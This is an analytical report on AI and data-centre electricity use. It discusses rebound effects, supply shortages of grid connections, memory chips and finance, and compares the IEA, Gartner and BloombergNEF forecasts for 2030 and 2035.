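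Economists express the rebound as a share of the expected saving. If a change is expected to save 100 units of electricity but extra use takes back 30, the rebound is 30% and the change still saves 70. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which is called Jevons' paradox or backfire. Jevons and some later economists thought this outcome inevitable. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) calls it a reasonable hypothesis but notes that other economists deny it.

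The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task falls in proportion to its energy use, and elasticity stays constant, then:

total electricity ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold fall in energy and price | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | one-tenth |
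| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives improved efficiency and elastic demand for computing as the two conditions for a direct rebound. But any increase in demand in response to a lower price produces some rebound. Total use rises only if demand is elastic in the economist's sense, with an elasticity above 1.

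Saving electricity alone wouldn't make AI much cheaper. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, according to the IEA. Running one kilowatt of equipment continuously for five years takes 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $4,400 at ten cents each, or around a tenth of the capital cost. Halving a chip's electricity use without changing its price or speed would therefore lower the total cost by only about 5%. Prices fall steeply when a better algorithm or a faster chip also reduces the hardware each task needs, as most recent improvements have done.

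In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that this makes Patterson and colleagues' 2022 prediction of a plateau unreliable. They say that a more efficient model doesn't imply lower total consumption, and that the opposite is "highly plausible". Their main evidence is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. Data centres' PUE also fell while their total electricity use rose.

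The rebound argument also covers indirect effects. Cheaper AI leads manufacturers to add it to speakers and refrigerators, which people then replace sooner. Targeted advertising can increase consumption of other products. People who save time with AI may spend it on something that uses more energy, such as travel. These effects matter for the environment, but most fall outside data-centre electricity use.

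The evidence is limited because efficiency and demand can rise together without one causing the other. Nvidia would probably have sold more chips in 2024 even without efficiency gains, because companies had just seen from ChatGPT what language models could do. Measuring the rebound requires knowing how much people would have used AI at the old price. A better test would be to cut the price of one model without changing the model.

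The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of quality, according to Epoch AI. Yet revenue at major AI companies rose fivefold over the past year, the IEA reports. Use must therefore have grown by more than prices fell, which is some indirect evidence that demand is elastic. But customers in 2026 are also paying for agents that can write and test software, which they couldn't have bought at any price in 2023. New abilities and lower prices both raise spending, and the revenue totals don't separate their effects.

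The 2010s suggest that Jevons' paradox is not a general law of computing. Between 2010 and 2018, electricity per compute instance fell about sixfold while the number of instances rose 6.5-fold. Even if efficiency had caused all of that growth, the rebound would have been only slightly over 100%. The true rebound was probably smaller, since films, shops and office software were moving online for other reasons too. Luccioni and colleagues accept that earlier warnings about computing's energy use were wrong, but they see no reason to assume that AI will follow the same pattern.

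For now, a shortage of computing has a similar effect whatever the elasticity. When customers want more than the available chips can supply, a company that halves the energy per task uses the freed chips for other tasks, so its output doubles while its electricity use stays about the same. Efficiency can reduce total electricity use only once companies have more chips than work for them.

### Grid connections, memory chips and money

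Several shortages limit how fast companies can add data centres. The IEA reports that a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

In December 2024, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had requested about 63 GW of new grid connections. By January 2026, requests had risen to over 230 GW, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never go ahead, so the total is a poor forecast of demand. But grid operators have to study each request, which delays the serious ones too.

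Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from gas. Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt data centre that xAI brought into operation in 122 days. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, and the IEA estimates that it must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Developers also need the same turbines that power companies are waiting for.

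AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so manufacturers can't simply switch production. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from nearly four months' supply to three weeks'. New factories take about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

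According to analysts cited by the IEA, current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. If those servers drew half their rated power on average, each year's additions would use about 110 TWh a year, not counting cooling. By comparison, electricity use by all data centres grew by 70 TWh in 2025. The memory shortage therefore rules out the fastest growth but still allows growth well above the recent rate.

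Money may become a tighter limit. Large cloud companies and their newer rivals plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA calculates that this will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a June 2026 projection that investment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. AI companies had already borrowed about $200 billion in 2025.

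The growth of electricity use therefore depends partly on investors' confidence. From October 2025 to February 2026, the newer cloud companies lost almost all of the stock-market gains they had made since March 2025. However, investors have kept paying for new sites. In an August 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion as evidence that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

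### Moratoria and public support

In the second quarter of 2025 alone, local opposition stopped or delayed 20 data centre projects in the United States worth an estimated $98 billion. Residents object to higher electricity prices, noise, pollution and water use. Luccioni and colleagues note that Ireland and the Netherlands have halted new data centres in some regions, and the Canadian province of Alberta limited new connections to 1.2 GW after companies asked for 16 GW.

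Such measures limit electricity use in one place, but developers can build elsewhere, and governments may change their minds. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 but has since invited applications for another 200 megawatts. At least 37 US states offer data centres tax incentives, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. China's government also supports the industry, although senior officials have warned of overinvestment and companies there have cancelled many projects.

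### Delays and lasting limits

Most of these shortages only delay growth. High prices for memory and turbines encourage manufacturers to build factories, and grid companies eventually add lines. The IEA expects physical constraints to ease after 2030. It therefore considers very fast growth less likely in the next few years but sees a chance of higher demand later.

Ostrovsky similarly argues that slow growth in US power generation doesn't show that the country can't build power stations, because demand has hardly grown for decades either. Companies willing to spend so much on chips can also afford expensive electricity. Existing grids could support another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, when demand was highest. Ostrovsky admits that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

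A lasting cap would need a limit that money can't remove, such as a ban that many countries adopted and kept. Even then, total electricity use would stop rising but wouldn't necessarily fall. For example, a shortage of electrical transformers limits how many new servers a company can connect this year, but the servers it connected last year keep running.

### What would make the total fall

Total electricity use would fall if people stopped finding new work for AI while each task kept getting more efficient, because companies would need fewer chips each year to do the same work. Chatbots could reach that point fairly soon, since the number of users and the time they spend reading are limited. Agents make a fall in total use much less likely for AI as a whole, unless they prove too unreliable or too expensive for most work.

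A collapse in investment would reduce power use faster, but not immediately. Installed chips don't become more efficient, and electricity is cheap compared with the chips, so a company that has already paid for its servers has good reason to run them as long as customers pay more than the running costs. Most AI chips are nearly new. Suppose each chip lasts five years and the stock grew at the rates given above, with computing tripling and power about doubling each year. If companies had bought no more chips after 2025, AI's power use would fall by only about 10% by the end of 2027. It would then drop quickly as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 wore out.

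A milder slowdown would leave electricity use rising for several years. If companies bought the same amount of computing every year as they did in 2025, and each year's chips were 40% more efficient than the previous year's, AI's power use would rise by about 60% by the end of 2028. It would return to nearly its 2025 level in 2030 and fall below it in 2031. If they instead bought the same amount of power capacity each year, power use would reach 2.7 times its 2025 level in 2030 and then level off.

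Electricity use could also fall while investment stayed high, if efficiency improved faster than computing grew. Hardware efficiency is now improving by 40% a year, so growth in computing would have to drop from threefold to below 1.4-fold a year and stay there for years. A breakthrough in chip design could raise that threshold. A better algorithm would reduce electricity use only if companies responded by running less computing, and so far they have run more.

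Total data-centre electricity use could still rise even if AI's use falls. Other data centres used 330 TWh in 2025, and if their use keeps growing by 6% a year, they will add about 20 TWh the following year. AI-focused sites would have to cut their use by 13% in that year to keep the total level.

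## 2024–2026: forecasts of total electricity to 2030 and 2035

None of the main forecasters expects data centres' total electricity use to fall. The IEA expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and Gartner expects over 1,200 TWh. Forecasts for 2035 range from about 700 TWh to 2,354 TWh.

Forecasters mostly work from chip and server sales, from planned projects or from past growth, and some combine these.

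### Chip and server shipments

The IEA starts from industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship. Its calculation resembles the one the Berkeley researchers use to estimate past electricity use:

electricity = rated power of servers in use × share of that power they draw × PUE × 8,760 hours

In the IEA's central scenario, companies install around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. As a simplified example of how this becomes an electricity forecast, suppose companies add an average of 15 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, or 75 GW in all. If the servers draw 60% of their rated power on average and the PUE is 1.15, their data centres use about 453 TWh a year. That is close to the IEA's figure of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030.

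If the servers draw 50% of their rated power instead, the estimate falls by 75 TWh to 378 TWh. That difference is larger than the growth in electricity use by all the world's data centres in 2025, and forecasters mostly have to guess what share of their rated power AI servers draw.

The method is most reliable for the next two or three years, because manufacturers can't quickly build new factories, which limits how many servers they can make. But the IEA's shipment projections cover only five years, so its figures for 2035 depend much more on judgement. Sales forecasts can be badly wrong even over short periods. IDC's 2007 forecast of the number of US servers in 2010 was a third too high.

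Forecasts that use this method also share some of their data. Smith and colleagues got theirs from the market-research firms IDC, S&P Global and Omdia, and the IEA also uses Omdia's projections. If Omdia overestimates chip shipments, both forecasts will probably be too high, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they used separate data.

### Planned projects and grid requests

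Utilities and grid operators usually start their forecasts from the data centres that developers have asked them to connect. This shows where new demand may appear, unlike a worldwide count of chips. But developers ask for far more power than they will use. Business Recorder reports that US utilities have received requests larger than their peak demand or existing generating capacity, and that some people suspect technology companies of approaching several utilities at once.

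Suppose a company plans to build one data centre and asks three utilities for a 1 GW connection. The utilities' forecasts then include 3 GW in total, which would use 26 TWh a year if it ran constantly. The company builds one site, which draws half of its connection's capacity on average and uses 4.4 TWh a year, a sixth of the 26 TWh. Drawing only half of the capacity is common, because operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, according to the IEA.

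Charging developers for a place in the queue helps show how many are serious. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study by Bloomberg's energy research firm, BloombergNEF, reports that requests to Ohio Power fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it made large customers commit money in advance. Some of the developers who left may have gone to another state, so the drop doesn't prove that more than half of the projects were not serious.

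Even projects with a definite site often remain plans. US developers have announced many data centres that would run on their own gas power, but satellite images show that only about a fifth have cleared land or started construction.

The IEA's worldwide list of planned commercial data centres is much smaller than the grid queues. If companies built everything on it, the world's data-centre capacity would at least double, whereas the requests in Texas alone are nearly three times the state's record demand. Such lists can be too short for later years, because a company can build a data centre in two to three years. Most of the sites that will open in 2033 are probably not on any list yet.

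### Past growth

The simplest method is to assume that electricity use grows at a constant rate from its 2025 level of 485 TWh. If it grows by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 2,330 TWh in 2035. At 12%, the average rate before 2025, it would reach about 1,510 TWh, and at 8%, about 1,050 TWh.

Forecasters who use this method must choose which trend to extend. In 2015, Andrae and Edler extended the growth in internet traffic and greatly overestimated electricity use. Extending the flat electricity use of the 2010s would have led to an underestimate. The method also doesn't account for limits on chips, power or money.

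### The IEA's four cases

In April 2025 the IEA published a central forecast of data centres' electricity use, called the Base Case, and three alternatives. In the Base Case, electricity use grows by about 15% a year, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or just under 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA expected annual growth of 30% for AI servers and 9% for conventional ones. AI servers account for almost half of the total increase and conventional servers for about a fifth. Other computing equipment, cooling and the buildings account for the rest.

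The IEA expected the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030. It forecast that use would rise from 2024 levels by about 240 TWh in the United States, about 175 TWh in China and just over 45 TWh in Europe.

The Lift-Off Case assumes that people adopt AI faster and that companies overcome the shortages. Manufacturers expand production, and developers become more flexible about where they build and how they get power. Electricity use triples to about 1,250 TWh by 2030 and passes 1,700 TWh in 2035. The IEA puts the 2035 figure at around 45% above the Base Case, which implies about 1,170 TWh for the Base Case that year.

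In the High Efficiency Case, people use digital services as much as in the Base Case, but each service uses less electricity. Companies choose smaller models where they are good enough, and improve software, chips and buildings faster. Data centres use about 970 TWh in 2035, a saving of a little over 15%. One measure is to run more AI on phones and other local devices, so part of the saving may just be electricity use moved out of data centres.

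The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption of AI. Companies struggle to make money from it and cut investment, while local opposition and shortages of power delay construction. Data centres use 670 TWh in 2030, after which the amount of installed equipment stops growing. People still use more digital services each year, but newer equipment does the extra work with about the same electricity, much as in the early 2010s. Data centres' electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh.

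The April 2025 cases cover a much wider range than the IEA considered shortly before. They differ by about 580 TWh in 2030 between Headwinds and Lift-Off. In an earlier IEA outlook, growth to 2030 could vary by as much as 170 TWh, according to Latitude Media. That outlook warned that any projections were "bound to be tentative".

### The 2026 update

A year later the IEA barely changed its central forecast. Its April 2026 update forecasts that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or 14% a year. The IEA judged that worsening shortages of memory chips, grid connections and other equipment would keep growth close to the path it forecast in 2025, even though spending on data centres had risen much faster than expected.

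In the update, the scenarios also differ less in the near term. The IEA now thinks very fast growth before 2030 is less likely, so Lift-Off stays closer to the Base Case at first. Headwinds and High Efficiency diverge from the Base Case later than before, because companies have already committed so much money and people are quickly adopting AI agents. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its existing cases after 2030, once manufacturers and grid companies have relieved the shortages.

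In the Base Case, electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, or 25% a year, half the rate in 2025. Use at other data centres rises from about 330 to 485 TWh, or 8% a year, slightly faster than in 2025. This rise makes up a third of the total increase.

The IEA's forecast also does not depend on spending continuing to rise steeply. The IEA estimates that it requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. That averages $780 billion a year, not much more than the $715 billion that cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. Not all of the $715 billion will go to data centres, but other companies will invest in them too.

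The IEA published its yearly *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026, during an energy crisis caused by disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. The outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief (Evans, 2026). That makes a large revision to the data-centre forecast less likely but doesn't rule one out, because data centres will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Raising their forecast by 30% would add less than 1% to the world total.

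### Gartner and BloombergNEF

Gartner's forecast is well above the IEA's. IANS reports that Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure implies growth of 22% a year from Gartner's lower estimate of 447 TWh for 2025.

Gartner also warns that the grid won't supply enough power for all the data centres that companies want to build. Such a shortage makes Gartner's forecast harder to reach unless developers generate much more power themselves. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, which could supply at most about 240 TWh a year.

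Power Technology's *Global data centre power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData* (2026) reports another research firm's forecast of an even faster rise. If consumption tripled between 2025 and 2030, it would grow by about 25% a year.

The highest of these totals for 2035 is BloombergNEF's. In November 2026, it forecast that data centres would use 2,354 TWh, or 7% of the world's electricity. The percentage is high partly because BloombergNEF's figures imply a world total of roughly 34,000 TWh in 2035, while the IEA's cases imply about 38,000 TWh. As a share of the IEA's total, 2,354 TWh would be about 6%.

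BloombergNEF forecasts that US data centres will need 194 GW in 2035, or 20% of the country's power (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). If 194 GW were their average power, they would use 1,700 TWh that year, but a fifth of US electricity would be only about 970 TWh if all other use stayed at its 2024 level. The 194 GW therefore seems to be capacity or peak demand, with average use a little under 60% of it.

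BloombergNEF also has a model that starts from AI chips. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that it puts US data center demand at about 118 GW in 2030 in the base model and 207 GW in 2033. A chip-based forecast for one country needs an assumption about where companies will install the chips. BloombergNEF expects 64% of the world's AI chips, measured by the power they need, to be in the United States in 2033, according to IT之家's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the share were 50%, AI chips in the US would need 22% less power.

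The 207 GW for 2033 is more than the 194 GW that BloombergNEF forecasts for 2035, probably because the larger figure is based on continued fast adoption of AI. IT之家 reports that, on that assumption, data centres worldwide add 1,935 TWh by 2033. Adding this to the 2025 total gives about 2,400 TWh, so in BloombergNEF's fast scenario, electricity use in 2033 exceeds its November forecast for 2035.

### The forecasts side by side

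The table gives worldwide electricity use in TWh. Where growth changes after 2030, the last column gives both rates.

| Forecast | Date | Starting total | 2030 | 2035 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case | April 2025 | 415 (2024) | 945 | about 1,170 | 15%, then 4% |
| IEA, Lift-Off | April 2025 | 415 (2024) | about 1,250 | over 1,700 | 20%, then 6% |
| IEA, High Efficiency | April 2025 | 415 (2024) | – | about 970 | 8% |
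| IEA, Headwinds | April 2025 | 415 (2024) | 670 | about 700 | 8%, then 1% |
| IEA, updated Base Case | April 2026 | 485 (2025) | 950 | – | 14% |
| Gartner | June 2026 | 447 (2025) | over 1,200 | – | 22% |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | about 600 | – | 2,354 | 15–16% |

BloombergNEF's starting total of 600 TWh is an estimate based on its statement in *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) that demand will "almost quadruple". If the total is for 2026, it is only slightly above Gartner's 565 TWh. If it is for 2025, it is about a quarter higher than the IEA's total.

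### Why the 2035 figures differ so much

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 is twice the IEA's Base Case, and most of the difference arises after 2030. If electricity use grows steadily from BloombergNEF's starting total to its 2035 forecast of 2,354 TWh, it reaches about 1,100 to 1,200 TWh in 2030, which is roughly a fifth above the IEA's figure and close to Gartner's. It then doubles by 2035, while the IEA's total grows by only about a quarter.

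The IEA's slowdown is plausible if companies stop increasing the amount of equipment they buy each year. If they keep installing 20 GW of AI servers a year after 2030 and each server lasts five years, they will have 100 GW running by 2035. On the earlier assumptions, these servers would use about 600 TWh a year. Other data centres would use about 560 TWh if their use grows by 3% a year from 485 TWh. The total would be 1,160 TWh, almost exactly the Base Case.

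Electricity use would greatly exceed that figure only if companies kept buying more AI servers each year than the year before, or if ordinary computing grew much faster. BloombergNEF seems to expect both. InternetUA's *До 2035 року дата-центри у США споживатимуть в 4 рази більше електроенергії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that only about half of the forecast US capacity will train and run AI models. If the same is true worldwide, the rest of the capacity will use around 1,200 TWh in 2035, as much as the IEA's Base Case gives for all data centres.

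That part of the forecast gets little attention, but it looks hard to justify. To reach 1,200 TWh in 2035, electricity use at data centres that don't focus on AI would have to grow by 14% a year, more than twice the rate in 2025. The categories may not match, though, because companies also install ordinary servers to support AI, and BloombergNEF may count those as non-AI capacity.

The IEA expects shortages to ease after 2030, just when growth in its Base Case slows, so shortages can't explain the slowdown. In 2026 the IEA described a possible upside, in effect admitting that its 2035 figure may be too low. If the Base Case's growth of 14% a year continued after 2030, the total would reach about 1,860 TWh in 2035, above the Lift-Off figure.

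### Forecasts that keep rising

In December 2025, BloombergNEF raised its US forecast for 2035 to 106 GW, 36% above its April 2025 forecast, which must have been about 78 GW. In July 2026 it raised the forecast another 83%, to 194 GW, about two and a half times the April figure. InternetUA also reports that EPRI has more than doubled its forecast and that S&P Global has raised its own by over a third.

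If forecasters keep revising upward, they have probably been too cautious and may do so again. But much of the change in their forecasts came from expectations, because actual electricity use can't have changed nearly as much. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres' electricity use was growing by 22% a year in 2025. At that rate, it would have grown by about 12% in the seven months in which BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 83%. Forecasters also read the same announcements and use some of the same data, so upward revisions by several of them are weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

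Short-range forecasts have a more mixed record. CBINEWS's *数据中心扩张到2030年将撞上电力高墙，电网供应或无法跟上需求* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites a Gartner forecast from two years earlier that AI-optimised servers would use 500 TWh in 2027. Gartner now expects them to use about 175 TWh in 2026, which is 31% of the 565 TWh it expects for all data centres. Their use would have to almost triple in a year to meet the old forecast. CBINEWS treats the new figures as higher than the old forecast, but it compares the new total for all data centres with the old figure for AI servers alone.

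Judging by Gartner's figures, other forecasts were too low. According to CBINEWS, Gartner's current figures exceed what Goldman Sachs had predicted for 2027. Gartner's forecast for 2030 is also above the highest scenario that Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment for data centres, published in early 2025.

In January 2024, the IEA forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency would together use just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. About 160 TWh of the central figure was for cryptocurrency, which the IEA's later data-centre totals leave out. Without cryptocurrency, the forecast was about 640 TWh. That was roughly 15% too high, since Gartner's figure for 2026 is 565 TWh and steady growth along the IEA's current path gives about 555 TWh. News reports often quoted only the 1,050 TWh, which makes the forecast look nearly twice as high as it should have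 been because that number is the top of the range and includes cryptocurrency.

The 2025 Base Case did better in its first year. Growth of 15% would have taken the total to about 477 TWh in 2025, and the IEA now estimates 485 TWh. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because manufacturers had already taken orders for many of that year's servers when the IEA published the forecast. The IEA also used the same kind of model to produce the forecast and the estimate.

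### Forecasters' interests

Many of the organisations involved stand to gain from particular forecasts. US utilities generally earn a regulated return on the power stations and lines they build, so a high forecast can support their requests to build more. Gartner urges technology managers to secure electricity supplies and also sells them advice. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a charity that supports clean energy, commissioned BloombergNEF's November study. The study's case for changing grid policy is more urgent if demand is about to quadruple.

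Technology companies can gain or lose from high forecasts, which encourage governments and utilities to supply more power but also alarm residents who worry about their electricity bills. Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists reviewers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also lists Koomey, Luccioni and Hinterholzer, who have disagreed with one another about past electricity use or about how much efficiency will limit future use. Reviewers don't necessarily endorse the result, but the IEA at least exposed its work to criticism from people with different interests and views.

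These interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they don't show how wrong the forecasts are. The IEA's forecast is easier to check than the others because the IEA publishes several cases and explains what drives them. It also kept its central forecast almost unchanged in 2026, when investment was booming and other forecasters were raising theirs.

### The case for doubting the forecasts

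Sceptics' best argument is the plateau that Koomey and Masanet measured, because the forecasters of 2007 and 2015 both underestimated efficiency gains. Energy per AI task is now falling much faster than energy per compute instance did in the 2010s. If AI use grows a little more slowly than forecasters expect, or efficiency improves a little faster, efficiency gains could offset the growth in use.

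Sceptics can also point to the duplicate grid requests and the risk that investors will stop paying for new sites if AI revenue disappoints.

These are good reasons to distrust the higher forecasts, but they apply less to the IEA's figure for 2030. That forecast is based on equipment rather than grid requests, and it already allows for better chips and software. It also starts from rapid growth that has already happened. Much of the one-off saving that produced the plateau is no longer available.

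The EPA's baselines for 2011, made about four years ahead, were about 50% to 85% too high, depending on the baseline and on which later estimate is right. If the IEA's forecast of 950 TWh for 2030 is too high by the same proportion, the true figure will be between about 510 and 630 TWh. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the 2025 total.

A forecast for 2035 could have a larger error. If the IEA's 950 TWh for 2030 is right, Andrae and Edler's middle scenario for that year was about three times too high. If the IEA's Base Case for 2035 is too high by the same factor, the true figure would be under 400 TWh, which is below today's. The same error in BloombergNEF's forecast would put the true figure at about 750 TWh. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Andrae and Edler looked 15 years ahead and started from internet traffic instead of equipment.

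### Does any scenario end below today's total?

In Headwinds, the lowest of the IEA's cases, data centres use about 700 TWh in 2035, 44% more than in 2025. This case already looks too low for the next few years. It puts the total at 670 TWh in 2030, so if use reaches about 560 TWh in 2026, it can grow by only 4 or 5% a year after that. In the High Efficiency Case, use doubles between 2025 and 2035, even though the IEA chose that case's assumptions to show how much electricity better technology could save.

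None of these cases describes a collapse. In Headwinds, companies earn less from AI than they hoped and build more slowly, but they keep replacing old servers and people keep using more AI. A financial crash that stopped most purchases of AI chips for several years, or a worldwide ban on large AI systems, would be a harsher scenario. No published forecast covers such events, but they could happen.

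Even then, the total would also depend on ordinary computing. Data centres not focused on AI would use about 485 TWh in 2030 on the IEA's central path, as much as all data centres used in 2025. If their use grew by only 3% a year from 2025, it would reach about 460 TWh in 2036. AI-focused sites would then have to use less than about 30 TWh, a fifth of what they used in 2025, to bring the total below its 2025 level. If other data centres' use didn't grow at all, AI-focused sites would only have to use less than the 155 TWh they used in 2025. A lower total in 2036 therefore requires a severe and lasting contraction in AI, or a milder one that coincides with another plateau in ordinary computing.
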